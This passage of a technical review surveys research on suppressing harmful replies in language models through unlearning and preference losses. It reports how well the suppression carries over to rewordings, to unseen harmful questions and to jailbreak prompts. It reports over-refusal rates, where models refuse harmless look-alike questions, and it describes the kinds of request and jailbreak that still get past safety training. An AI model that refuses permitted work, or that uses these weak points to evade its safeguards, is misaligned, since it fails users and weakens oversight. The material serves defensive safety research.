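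The example of the author who writes in English comes from the same paper. Word overlap between the model's reply and the official answer also fell, from 1.00 to 0.20. The probability score of 0.06 understates how thoroughly NPO suppressed the official sentence, because *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) defines TOFU's probability score as a geometric mean over tokens. If the official answer is 20 tokens long, a fall from 0.98 to 0.06 takes the probability of the whole sentence from about 67% to about one in 10<sup>24</sup>. The fact survived because the model could still state it in a shorter sentence.

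A model that knew nothing about the author might also guess English, so this example is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of Li and colleagues' other examples, from Llama 3.1 8B, share the problem. When asked how an author's birthplace, Baghdad, had influenced his work, the model mentioned Baghdad, which the question had already named. A question about a second book by another author is more convincing. The official answer's score had fallen to 0.17, but the model still gave the exact title, "The Village That Vanished". The comparison with the model that never saw the answers matters more than any single example, because that model would make the same lucky guesses.

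### Why both results can hold

Both Ren and Sutherland and Yin et al. found that rewordings lose probability, while Li et al. found that some gain it. The most likely explanation is that they tracked different rewordings. The first two groups supplied the texts, and the model under training would rarely write ChatGPT's version of a chat reply. Li et al. took theirs from the model's own most likely replies, which squeezing should favor. If so, supplied rewordings tend to lose probability, while those the model already favors can gain it in the same run.

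This is an inference from separate experiments, which also differ in other ways that might explain the conflict. Ren and Sutherland used DPO, which also raises the likelihood of a preferred reply, while Li and colleagues used losses that only lower likelihoods. The suppressed texts also started at different likelihoods. A TOFU answer is nearly certain before unlearning, so suppressing it must shift a large share of the probability for that question to other answers. A rejected chat reply with a log-likelihood of −120 has almost no probability to shift.

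Some evidence from within TOFU supports the inference. The benchmark supplies rewordings of its answers, and a standard measure called paraphrase probability is their average score. Li and colleagues combine it with three other measures into one forgetting score. On that score, NPO matched the model that had never seen the answers, at 0.58 with Llama 3.2 1B and 0.57 with Llama 3.1 8B. Yet the judge found the NPO model's replies much closer to the official answers than that model's replies were. The combined score, which relies partly on supplied rewordings, thus did not reflect a failure that appeared in the model's own replies. This evidence is only suggestive, because the combined score could hide a poor result on any one of its four parts.

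The gap matters because users see natural phrasings far more often than ChatGPT's stiff rewordings. If a model gives some piece of harmful advice in ten natural phrasings, each with a probability of 1%, and training raises each to 2%, the advice appears in 20% of replies instead of 10%. Over the same run, the probability of ChatGPT's rewording may drop from one in 10<sup>60</sup> to one in 10<sup>80</sup>, but no user would have seen it in either case.

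A direct test would use one model, one loss and a set of harmful prompts:

1. Before training, sample many replies to each prompt. Choose one harmful reply to suppress and keep the others that give the same advice. These are the model's own rewordings.
2. Have a different model write a second set of rewordings of the suppressed reply.
3. Score both sets throughout training and compare those that started out equally likely. If they move together, starting likelihood explains the difference and authorship doesn't matter.
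4. At each checkpoint, sample new replies and count how many still give the advice, because a fixed list would miss phrasings that only appear later.

The last step measures the total probability of the advice in any wording, which developers care about most. The first three steps would show why that probability changed.

### Rewording the question

Experimenters have more often reworded the question than the answer. *TULIP* (2026) tested unlearned models on TOFU's rephrased questions. NPO and its simplified version, SimNPO, scored far worse on forgetting than they had on the original wording. The paper's own method, which changes the model's internal representations at the layers where the answer becomes readable, remained effective. The paper's explanation is that NPO lowers the likelihood of an answer to one particular question but leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

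*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared types of rewording for English questions in three model families, recording which type in each pair gave the correct answer a higher likelihood. Questions reworded with a modal verb (such as "can" or "might") did so in 77.7% of their comparisons before unlearning with SimNPO and 67.6% after. Changes to subordinate clauses ranked second both before and after, and changes to the kind of sentence, such as from a question to a command, ranked third. The types of rewording that made the correct answer most likely before unlearning were therefore mostly the same ones that did so afterwards.

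That only loosely fits the idea that a text's likelihood before unlearning predicts whether it survives unlearning. A win rate compares rewordings with one another, so it could stay the same even if unlearning had made every answer far less likely. The modal-verb result also comes from only 28 questions.

### What is known about harmful text

The likelihood curves above track general chat, programs and facts about invented people, and none isolates harmful replies. Anthropic-HH includes conversations about harmful requests, so some of Ren and Sutherland's 500 prompts may have been harmful, but their averages don't separate them. Results for harmful replies could differ, because a model asked about an invented author has no default reply as strong as a safety-trained model's refusal. A model that usually complies with harmful requests is probably closer to the TOFU models, since it has many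 ways to phrase the same advice.

No published study seems to have tracked the likelihood of reworded harmful replies through training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues scored harmful replies that they had written in advance, but these answered different questions and did not reword the trained replies. The nearest measurement rewords the requests. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), xAI's Grok-3 rewrote harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for jailbreaks, without adding any disguise. The experiment then took 100 samples per request on a subset of 100 requests, and counted the requests that drew at least one harmful reply:

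| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Requests that looked safe in their original wording were often unsafe in another. The right-hand column includes only the worst rewording of each request, so it overstates the effect of a typical one. Picking the worst of many attempts would raise the rate somewhat even if all the wordings were equally dangerous. The models' developers had also used a mixture of safety methods, so the result can't be attributed to suppressing particular harmful replies. It still shows that a model that refuses one wording of a harmful request may not refuse another.

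*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) tested suppression directly by unlearning a list of harmful examples. This cut the attack success rate on those question sets to nearly zero, but jailbreak prompts still succeeded far more often than against the paper's own method, which makes the model forget everything outside a set of permitted subjects. The test again measures how well suppression holds when the request changes, and it does not score the replies.

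The most direct evidence that this kind of training can fail on harmful replies comes from a very small experiment. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop a one-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one, the rejected replies were the kind of harmful compliance the model had already shown. After training, the model favored the preferred reply in nearly every pair, and the margin between preferred and rejected replies reached 1.0, but the replies it generated didn't change at all, even on the training prompts. In another attempt with near-perfect training measurements, the model refused none of 16 harmful requests outside the training data.

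The paper's explanation is that DPO's training measurements compare two fixed texts, while a model's behavior depends on how it starts its own reply. The reported numbers are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that training changed the probabilities too little. DPO software usually multiplies the margin by $\beta$, which was 0.1 here, so a margin of 1.0 would mean that the gap had widened by 10 log units. If all of that came from the rejected reply, its probability fell by a factor of about 22,000. Over a reply of 50 tokens, that is an average drop of less than a fifth in each token's probability. On this reading, the exact text became very rare, as nearly any long text is, but the model remained almost as likely as before to give the same advice in slightly different words.

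## Tests on harmful questions absent from training

Most of the likelihood curves for paraphrases come from ordinary text, so they are weak evidence of how a model will answer harmful questions absent from its training. Two groups each tested this directly by suppressing a set of harmful replies, then asking the model different harmful questions and counting how often it complied. In both studies, compliance fell almost as far on the new questions as on the trained ones.

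### Gradient ascent on harmful answers

In the earlier test, from 2023, Yao and colleagues took harmful questions and answers from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and kept its split into training and test questions. They used gradient ascent to lower the likelihood of the harmful answers in the training part. The term that protects ordinary output used TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. Only one variant, labeled "mismatch" here, included the term that teaches unrelated replies. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on BookCorpus, a collection of books, with no suppression.

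They then sampled 200 trained questions and 200 unseen ones, and a moderation model judged the replies:

| Model | Training | Harmful replies, trained questions | Harmful replies, unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | None | 47% | 53% |
| | Books only | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| | Gradient ascent | 1% | 3% |
| | Gradient ascent and mismatch | 6% | 7% |
| OPT-2.7B | None | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| | Books only | 15% | 16% |
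| | Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 4% |
| | Gradient ascent and mismatch | 3% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 54% | 51.5% |
| | Books only | 51% | 52.5% |
| | Gradient ascent | 2% | 1% |
| | Gradient ascent and mismatch | 1% | 3% |

After gradient ascent, the largest gap between trained and unseen questions is 2.5 percentage points, or five questions out of 200. Yao and colleagues conclude that the models unlearned the concept of harmful behavior, not just the listed answers.

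That conclusion is too strong, because the replies were mostly blank space or nonsense. After plain gradient ascent, only 10% of the tokens in OPT-1.3B's replies to unseen questions were distinct, down from 80%. A model that no longer produces sentences in response to certain questions won't give harmful advice on them, but it hasn't learned to distinguish harmful advice from other text. The runs on books show how much a drop in quality alone can reduce the harmful rate. They cut OPT-2.7B's rate on unseen questions from 52.5% to 16%, and the model's answers to ordinary questions got much worse.

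OPT-1.3B trained with the mismatch term kept a normal variety of tokens instead of collapsing in this way, and it still gave harmful replies to only 7% of unseen questions. But the mismatch term teaches the model to change the subject, so this run doesn't show that suppression alone generalizes to such questions.

The unseen harmful questions also came from the same dataset as the trained ones, and the ordinary questions in both training and testing came from TruthfulQA. A model could therefore do well by learning which dataset a question resembles. Yao and colleagues noticed a related problem: when the harmful and ordinary examples had very different formats, the model relied on the format to decide what to output. They therefore chose two datasets in question-and-answer form. In a separate experiment on factual errors in the same paper, they say that the model only has to learn which questions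 to answer and which to avoid. The same may be true of harmful questions. If so, suppression generalizes only to unseen questions that look like the trained ones, and it may fail on disguised requests.

### The ripple effect study

A year later, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested disguised requests in *Safe Unlearning*. Their later revision, *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, used newer models and a different set of harmful questions. They call the spread of suppression to harmful content absent from training the "ripple effect".

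The revised study drew 100 training questions and 100 different test questions from HarmBench. The starting models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and each went through seven conditions:

- No defense, which here means fine-tuning on ordinary chats only.
- Supervised refusal training, which raises the likelihood of refusals to the harmful questions.
- DPO with a large $\beta$, a weak push.
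- DPO with a small $\beta$, a strong push.
- RMU and Circuit Breaker, two methods that disrupt the model's internal representations of harmful text.
- Safe Unlearning, which adds an NPO-style term against harmful replies to the refusal training.

Training for all of these models also included ordinary chats but no jailbreak prompts, so the jailbreaks in the test were new as well.

In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues had the uncensored model write 20 replies to each of 100 questions. To keep the harmful replies varied, they used only the five per question that shared the least wording with the rest, which gave 500 in total.

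That version has the fullest set of results for unseen questions. The models were Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a chat model built on Llama 2, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Both had weak safety training. The training questions came from AdvBench, and the unseen ones from two other collections with 100 and 217 questions. Each question appeared plain and inside 20 different jailbreak prompts. These are the results for the collection of 100:

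| Model | Training | Attack success, plain | Attack success, jailbreaks | Perplexity of harmful replies | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | None | 7.0% | 82.6% | 3.4 | 8.0% |
| | Refusal training | 1.0% | 68.6% | 3.8 | 30.0% |
| | DPO | 0% | 11.9% | 1,300 | 37.2% |
| | Safe Unlearning | 0% | 4.4% | 110,000 | 24.0% |
| Mistral | None | 10.0% | 79.8% | 3.7 | 3.6% |
| | Refusal training | 0% | 38.5% | 3.2 | 26.4% |
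| | DPO | 0% | 14.5% | 1,100 | 13.2% |
| | Safe Unlearning | 0% | 6.9% | 48 million | 19.6% |

The last column comes from 250 harmless XSTest questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process in Python. On the 217 questions, Safe Unlearning cut the jailbreak success rate from 84.0% to 5.2% in Vicuna and from 78.3% to 5.7% in Mistral.

After Vicuna was trained on only 20 harmful questions, jailbreaks succeeded 7.7% of the time on the 100 unseen questions. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained on roughly 100,000 safety examples and then with PPO, still answered 38.0% of the same jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that PPO had few harmful replies to penalize, because a model rarely produces them after supervised safety training.

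### What the suppression term adds

Safe Unlearning and refusal training use the same data, and their losses differ only in the term that lowers the likelihood of harmful replies. That term therefore accounts for the difference between their results. The experiments by Razin and colleagues couldn't isolate this effect.

On plain questions the extra term hardly mattered, since refusal training alone had already brought attack success to 1.0% or less. On jailbreaks it cut the success rate from 68.6% to 4.4% in Vicuna and from 38.5% to 6.9% in Mistral. The revised study repeated the comparison on three larger and smaller versions of Qwen2.5, again on the unseen HarmBench questions. The fourth column gives two other kinds of attack:

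| Model | Training | Attack success, handwritten jailbreaks | Attack success, other attacks | Perplexity of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | No defense | 45.5% | 65%, 75% | 2.00 |
| | Refusal training | 40.1% | 63%, 76% | 2.01 |
| | Safe Unlearning | 0.6% | 4%, 0% | 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No defense | 43.5% | 59%, 86% | 1.94 |
| | Refusal training | 22.7% | 64%, 89% | 1.93 |
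| | Safe Unlearning | 0.2% | 5%, 0% | 5.7 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No defense | 42.7% | 53%, 90% | 1.94 |
| | Refusal training | 22.9% | 62%, 91% | 1.94 |
| | Safe Unlearning | 0.2% | 1%, 0% | 2.8 × 10<sup>8</sup> |

The result also held for the 32-billion-parameter model, which is several times the size of the models in most of this research. General ability barely changed. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, the largest loss relative to no defense was 0.16 points. Refusal training alone did not reduce the success of the other attacks. On Llama 3.1 it raised the success rates of two further attacks from 39% to 48% and from 75% to 81%, while Safe Unlearning kept them at 1% and 7%.

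Perplexity is a second measure of generalization. In the 2024 version, the log-probability per token of harmful replies to the training questions fell by 13.7 in Vicuna and 19.3 in Mistral. For harmful replies to the two collections of unseen questions, it fell by 10.4 and 12.2 in Vicuna and by 16.4 and 18.7 in Mistral. The drops on unseen questions were therefore 76% to 97% as large as those on the training questions. Refusal training left perplexity roughly unchanged.

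The models' behavior looks more like avoidance than forgetting. Vicuna and Mistral choose among 32,000 tokens, so a model guessing at random would have a perplexity of 32,000. After Safe Unlearning, both models had a far higher perplexity than that on harmful replies. To score that high, a model has to identify the next harmful word and lower its probability. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can also hide how uneven the change is. When Zhang and colleagues colored each token of one unseen harmful reply by its probability, the words that named harmful steps had become very unlikely, while other words had not.

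### The weak and strong settings of DPO

In the revised study, the weak DPO setting stopped Llama 3.1 from answering plain harmful questions, but many jailbreaks still worked. The setting hardly changed the perplexity of harmful replies.

Refusal training shows the same pattern more clearly. Perplexity barely changes, yet the model complies with almost no plain questions. A model can learn to refuse by changing only the first few words of its reply, and the rest of the harmful text can stay as likely as before once the model has begun it. Jailbreaks exploit this by getting the model to begin. A test on plain questions therefore gives almost no evidence about whether suppression has spread, because a model can pass it without any suppression.

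The strong setting applied more suppression, but with it Llama refused 35.6% of the harmless look-alike questions in XSTest. In the 2024 results, most of the over-refusal came from teaching the model to refuse. Refusal training alone raised over-refusal from 8.0% to 30.0% in Vicuna and from 3.6% to 26.4% in Mistral, and adding the suppression term lowered it to 24.0% and 19.6%. These results don't support the general claim that suppressing harmful replies also suppresses nearby harmless ones. DPO was inconsistent, with the highest over-refusal rate of the four conditions in Vicuna (37.2%) and, apart from the untrained model, the lowest in Mistral (13.2%).

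### Why it might spread

Zhang and colleagues attribute this generalization to similarities among harmful replies. A jailbreak changes the request much more than the reply. In their plot of the model's internal representations of requests, plain harmful questions clustered together, but the same questions inside jailbreak prompts formed new clusters. Refusal training teaches a model to recognize harmful requests, so the model misses requests whose representations have moved. Because harmful replies stay more alike, lowering the likelihood of some should also lower the likelihood of the rest, whether or not a jailbreak disguises the question.

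In Ren and Sutherland's update formula, this claim means that the similarity kernel is large between harmful replies even when the questions have little in common. Two kinds of evidence support it.

The plots of replies come from Mistral before any unlearning. Zhang and colleagues fed the model each reply without its question and took the last layer's representation at the last token. Harmful and harmless replies formed separate groups. This rules out the question as the cause of the grouping, but the harmless replies answered harmless questions, so the groups also differ in subject. The plots also reduce thousands of dimensions to two, and they don't show that replies closer to the trained ones lost more probability. Zhang and colleagues list the reason for the clustering as an open question.

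Safe Unlearning also lowered the probability of particular words in replies to unseen questions. A training reply about an illegal purchase and a reply to an unseen question about airport security both recommended false identity papers. Safe Unlearning reduced the probability of the key word at that point in the unseen reply from 0.153 to 0.0000002. The probability also fell for words that appeared in no training reply. In a reply to an unseen question about hiring a killer, the probability of one such word fell from 0.510 to 0.00004.

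Stock openings also became less likely, but only in replies to harmful questions. The probability that a reply to an unseen harmful question would open with "Here", which starts many step-by-step answers, dropped from 0.230 to about one in 60 billion. For a question about business etiquette in Japan, the probability barely changed, going from 0.934 to 0.928.

The resemblance between harmful replies does not easily explain this last result. When the model chooses its first word, it has only the question to go on. If "Here" is nearly impossible after one question and almost certain after another, the model must be telling the questions apart, which is what refusal training teaches. The resemblance between harmful replies can only have an effect once a reply has begun. Both mechanisms are probably present, with recognition of the question preventing harmful replies to plain requests and the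 resemblance between replies stopping at least some jailbreaks.

The models also kept the underlying facts. GPT-4o wrote 100 harmless questions that drew on the same knowledge as the suppressed replies, such as how a city's water supply works. Llama gave detailed, useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. "Unlearning harmful knowledge" is therefore a loose description, since the models still had the knowledge but had stopped using it harmfully. *Exclusive Unlearning* reports another sign that harmful abilities survive this kind of training. Its method, which also lowers likelihoods, produced a model that answered almost no harmful questions, but fine-tuning on 400 ordinary examples brought the attack success rate back to about 40%.

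A hundred questions are too few to measure how much benign knowledge a model loses, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. *RippleBench* (2025) calls this kind of damage a "ripple effect", defined as any unintended change in knowledge related to what was unlearned. It builds its test questions by retrieving topics related to an unlearned topic from Wikipedia. Developers who want unlearning to spread to unseen harmful questions also have to check whether it spreads to benign knowledge.

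### Where the spread stops

If suppression spreads because harmful replies overlap, it should fail where they don't overlap. Zhang and colleagues found this when they examined the attacks that still worked.

One group of failures involves dispersed knowledge, where harmful answers to the same request can differ widely. Instructions for building a weapon tend to repeat the same materials and steps, so suppressing one version covers much of the next. A persuasive article that denies a historical atrocity can take many forms. In one comparison, two sampled articles of this kind shared few arguments, while two sets of weapon instructions matched closely. The comparison uses only two replies to each request, but it fits the theory. It also suggests that suppression should carry over less to questions with more varied harmful replies, which others could test.

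To find other weak points, they attacked the unlearned Llama model with 240 questions from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark with 16 categories of risk taken from regulations and company policies. The failures fell into two further groups:

- Implicit harms, where no single statement is dangerous. Most failures on discrimination, hate and harm to children were of this kind. A request to sort people's profiles by nationality is an example, because the reply can be biased without containing any harmful fact.
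- Policy-dependent requests, where the harm lies in the purpose or depends on the rules in force. Instructions for building a chemical sprayer may serve a farmer or an attacker. Failures on privacy, sexual content and violence often belonged here.

In these cases the harmful reply looks much like a harmless one, so a method that works by separating the two has little difference to use. The training questions probably matter as well. HarmBench consists mostly of requests that nearly everyone would call harmful, and a model trained on a hundred such requests gets no borderline examples.

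### Reasons to discount the numbers

The perplexity results probably overstate how far the training's effect extends to unseen harmful questions. The same uncensored model wrote both the harmful training replies and the harmful replies to unseen questions on which Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity. These replies share stylistic habits, such as a cheerful opening, bold headings and numbered steps. Ren and Sutherland found with ChatGPT's rewordings that training can spread through a writer's style, so some of the rise in perplexity may come from the uncensored model's style. A clean check would score harmful replies written by people and harmless replies from the uncensored model. If style were driving the result, the harmless replies would become less likely too.

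Shared style can't explain the attack success rates as well, because the tested model writes its own replies in those tests. The uncensored model is a variant of Llama 3, so its style may be close to Llama 3.1's. But Mistral and Qwen come from other developers, and suppression spread at least as well in them.

The attack success rates have their own weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so their test could miss harmful replies that random sampling would produce. The averages also don't show how many questions remain open to a persistent attacker. In the 2024 version of the paper, they counted a question as broken if it drew an unsafe reply either plain or inside any of the jailbreaks. By that count, Safe Unlearning left 45% of the 100 unseen questions broken in Vicuna and 70% in Mistral, down from 100% in both. Yet the average jailbreak worked only 4.4% of the time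 on Vicuna and 6.9% on Mistral. Zhang and colleagues say that many of the unsafe replies merely agreed to help and gave no harmful details, so the true share of broken questions may be considerably lower.

The baseline in the revised study also makes the gains look larger than a developer would see. Its "no defense" model had already been fine-tuned on ordinary chats, which can weaken refusals. In a different setting, *Exclusive Unlearning* reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medical questions alone raised the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 18.1% to 60.3%. The released Llama 3.1 may therefore have been safer than the 25% attack success rate on plain questions suggests. This doesn't affect the comparison between refusal training and Safe Unlearning, because both had the same starting point.

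### A later test on the same questions

*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) includes a useful check, because it reused the harmful questions, the 20 jailbreak prompts and the judge from the 2024 version of Zhang and colleagues' study. As a baseline for its own method, it applied gradient ascent to 40,000 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF while training the model to keep its medical skills. It also ran DPO on 40,000 pairs with the same medical training. Gradient ascent brought attack success on the plain unseen questions to 0% in all four models. On jailbreaks of the 100-question set the picture was different:

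| Model | Released model | Medical training only | With gradient ascent | With DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 48.6% | 21.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.1% | 60.3% | 25.5% | 3.5% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 14.2% | 39.2% | 22.5% | 20.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 29.2% | 45.9% | 42.1% | 28.6% |

Gradient ascent made all four models less vulnerable to jailbreaks than medical training alone did, though only by about four points in the largest. Three of the four were still more vulnerable than their released versions. With 80 times as many harmful examples as Zhang and colleagues used, suppression extended to new questions but much less to new ways of disguising harmful questions.

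The paper's explanation is that gradient ascent damages the region of the model's representations where harmful questions lie, and that jailbreaks move a question out of that region toward ordinary requests. Its plots show this movement for requests. Zhang and colleagues saw the same movement but argued that it shouldn't matter, because the replies stay similar.

The difference in results may come from the rest of the loss. Gradient ascent in *Exclusive Unlearning* had no refusal term. The model learned to produce gibberish on harmful questions, and a filter then replaced the gibberish with a fixed refusal. Results also depended heavily on the data used to preserve the model's skills. With the same harmful examples, jailbreak success in Llama-3.2-1B was 21.0% with medical training and 0.6% with mathematical training. In OLMo-2-1B, the rates were 22.5% and 0%. Medical answers, like harmful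 ones, give practical advice in steps, so training on them may protect the wording that gradient ascent is meant to suppress. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but the large change shows that how far suppression spreads depends on what else the model is learning at the time.

### Why one experiment helped and the other backfired

The ripple effect study and the refusal-training experiment seem to contradict each other. Both used DPO on safety-trained chat models of about the same size, and both tested harmful requests outside the training set. In one the model grew safer, and in the other its refusal rate collapsed. Their designs differ in several ways:

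| | Razin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, revised study |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Over 70% set one refusal against another | All set a refusal against a harmful reply |
| Writer of the rejected reply | The model being trained | An uncensored variant of Llama 3 |
| Loss on ordinary chats | None | Yes |
| Strength | One pass over the data, at the largest stable learning rate tried | Four passes, with a weak and a strong setting for DPO |
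| Test | Plain requests | Plain requests and jailbreaks |

The type of pair explains most of the contradiction. Refusals rose in Razin and colleagues' filtered runs, where nearly all pairs probably contrasted a refusal with a harmful reply, even though the source of the replies, the loss and the learning rate stayed the same. However, these runs involved far fewer updates, which makes this explanation less certain.

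The source of the rejected text matters less than one might expect, since self-written replies worked in the filtered run and replies from other models worked in the run on the human-labeled gold pairs. The squeezing effect was probably also a smaller risk than usual for text from another model, because harmful replies from the uncensored model had a perplexity of only 1.71 under Llama 3.1 before safety training. That is an average probability of about 58% per token (geometric mean), so the replies were close to what Llama might have written itself once it began to comply. Their advantage is that the uncensored model can write as many as needed.

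The loss on ordinary chats doesn't explain why refusals rose, since Razin and colleagues' gold run succeeded without it. It keeps the model usable. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from Safe Unlearning, Llama's MT-Bench score fell from 6.78 to 3.23 and Mistral's from 5.55 to 4.13. When they removed the refusal term, both models answered harmful questions with meaningless repetition, as Yao and colleagues' models had. Razin and colleagues' gold-trained models might also have refused harmless questions, which a test on unsafe prompts alone can't show.

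Stronger training has opposite effects in the two designs. When both replies in a pair are refusals, it moves more probability away from refusing. When one is harmful, it makes that reply and similar ones less likely, and the benefit shows up on unseen jailbreaks. With pairs of two refusals, weaker training limits the damage, but the model still learns nothing about harmful replies because the data contains none.

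## Experiments that change the training data or the loss

The refusal-training experiment and the ripple effect study differed in their pairs, losses and strength, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Other researchers have changed one of these at a time, usually to fix a fault in DPO or NPO. Their experiments also test what determines carry-over, although several measured only likelihoods or general quality, not how the trained model responds to harmful questions.

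### Suppressing the model's own rewordings

In the TOFU experiment, NPO raised the probability of the most likely rewordings of a forgotten answer. Li and colleagues therefore suppressed those rewordings too, an approach they call bootstrapping because the model itself supplies the extra targets.

The token-level loss, BS-T, acts at each position of the unwanted text in three steps:

1. Take the few tokens that the model finds likeliest at this position and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. Call this distribution $q$.
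2. Mix it with the actual next token: $t = \lambda q + (1-\lambda)e$, where $e$ is 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others.
3. Lower the log-probability of every token in proportion to its share of $t$.

Summed over positions, this gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-T}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\sum_{k}\sum_{v} t_k(v)\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<k})\right]$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is gradient ascent, which raises the logit of every token except the target in proportion to its probability. BS-T subtracts $\lambda q(v)$ from that increase. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.6, the target 0.2 and a third token 0.1, and BS-T uses these three. Gradient ascent raises the most likely token's logit by 0.6, and BS-T with $\lambda = 0.5$ raises it by 0.27. BS-T lowers that logit only if $\lambda$ is larger than the combined probability of the chosen tokens, which is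 0.9 here. Li and colleagues describe BS-T as suppressing the whole neighborhood of likely tokens, but with a moderate $\lambda$ it only weakens the squeezing.

The sequence-level loss, BS-S, uses whole replies. For each prompt in the forget set, the model writes several high-confidence replies, and these join the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-S}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(D_f) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\hat{D}_f)$$

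$\hat{D}_f$ holds the sampled replies, and $\mathcal{L}$ can be any unlearning loss. Developers can sample once before training or repeatedly during it. Repeated sampling should catch wordings that become likely only later in training, but Li and colleagues' theory covers only samples fixed before training. In that theory, each sampled reply contributes its own similarity kernel, so a rewording loses probability if it resembles any sampled reply.

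Both losses steadily lowered the likelihood of the official answers and of the model's most likely replies throughout training on TOFU. The BS-S result isn't surprising, since its extra targets come from the same model as the replies that Li and colleagues tracked. BS-T is better evidence that the effect carries over to other replies, because it never trains on those replies as whole texts.

The benchmark scores changed less. TOFU's overall score combines forgetting with how well the model keeps its other abilities:

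| Model and share forgotten | NPO | BS-T | BS-S | Model that never saw the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 10% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 5% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

In the 10% setting, the forgetting half of the score was at most 0.01 higher with BS-S than with NPO, so nearly all of the gain was in retained ability. The forgetting half also did not detect the rewordings that remained after NPO, which makes it a poor measure of a method meant to remove them.

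The second test used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with biological or computer attacks. NPO cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 64% to 27%, and both bootstrapped losses cut it to 26%, where random guessing would score 25%. On the computer security questions, accuracy fell from 45% to 30% with NPO, 28% with BS-T and 27% with BS-S. The methods differed more on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where accuracy fell from 58% to 44% with NPO but only to 52% and 54% with the bootstrapped losses. Neither benchmark requires the model to write anything harmful. The experiments therefore support the claim that wider suppression reaches rewordings, but they don't show whether it reaches harmful replies to new questions.

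### Raising the model's own replies instead

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, also drew on the model's own samples, but their loss pushes those samples up. They distrusted the preferred replies in PKU-SafeRLHF, many of which turned out to be harmful themselves, and kept only the replies that people had marked as harmful. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the change in a reply's log-likelihood relative to the reference model. For each harmful reply $y^-$ and $K$ sampled replies $y_1, \dots, y_K$, their loss is

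$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta(y_i) - \alpha\,\Delta(y^-)\right)$$

This is DPO with a group average in place of a single preferred response. The experiments use $K = 11$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$.

The two groups appear to give opposite advice about a model's likely replies because those replies differed in content. The TOFU model's likeliest replies restated the answer it was trained to forget, so raising their likelihood would have undone the training. Duan and colleagues added moral instructions to the prompts when they sampled, which made the replies mostly harmless.

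They trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts. For the tests they used separate prompts from the same dataset and a reward model trained on safety judgments. Lower scores mean less harmful replies:

| Training | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 1.36 |
| Gradient ascent on the harmful replies | 1.21 |
| An NPO-style loss on the harmful replies | −0.91 |
| DPO on the dataset's own pairs | −1.02 |
| DPO, with the model's samples as preferred responses | −2.97 |
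| The group loss | −4.27 |
| The group loss, without moral instructions when sampling | 1.09 |

The NPO-style row bears most directly on carry-over. That training used no preferred responses, yet the model's replies to unseen harmful prompts became less harmful. Also raising the likelihood of safe replies brought a further gain about as large. Without the moral instructions, the group loss raised the likelihood of replies that were often harmful, and nearly all the benefit disappeared.

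Gradient ascent did much worse here than in the 2023 tests by Yao and colleagues. Duan and colleagues call this catastrophic unlearning, but the training was more likely too weak, since it barely changed the model's MMLU score (38.61 before, 38.63 after) or its helpfulness score.

Better preferred replies had little effect on harm. In a repeat with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, GPT-4o filtered the samples for quality. The harmfulness score went from −15.13 to −15.35, while helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. None of these tests included jailbreaks.

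### Separate terms for refusing and for suppressing

DPO couples raising the likelihood of the refusal with lowering the likelihood of the harmful reply. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that this coupling makes DPO a bad loss for safety, for two reasons.

One reason is that the shared weight shrinks too early. It depends only on the gap between the two replies, so lowering the harmful reply's likelihood can reduce the weight to almost nothing before the refusal becomes any more likely. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value they used, the weight drops from 0.5 to under 0.01 once the gap has widened by 10 log units. A 200-token harmful reply can lose 10 log units if each of its tokens becomes about 5% less likely.

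Their other reason concerns replies outside the data. If each reply were a single token, DPO would push one logit up and one down and leave the rest alone. Zhao and colleagues replace it with ordinary refusal training plus NPO on the harmful reply, a combination they call DOOR. The refusal term has a constant weight. In the same single-token picture, with $W$ for NPO's fading weight, the push on the logits is

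$$e_{\text{refusal}} - W e_{\text{harmful}} - (1-W)\,\pi_\theta$$

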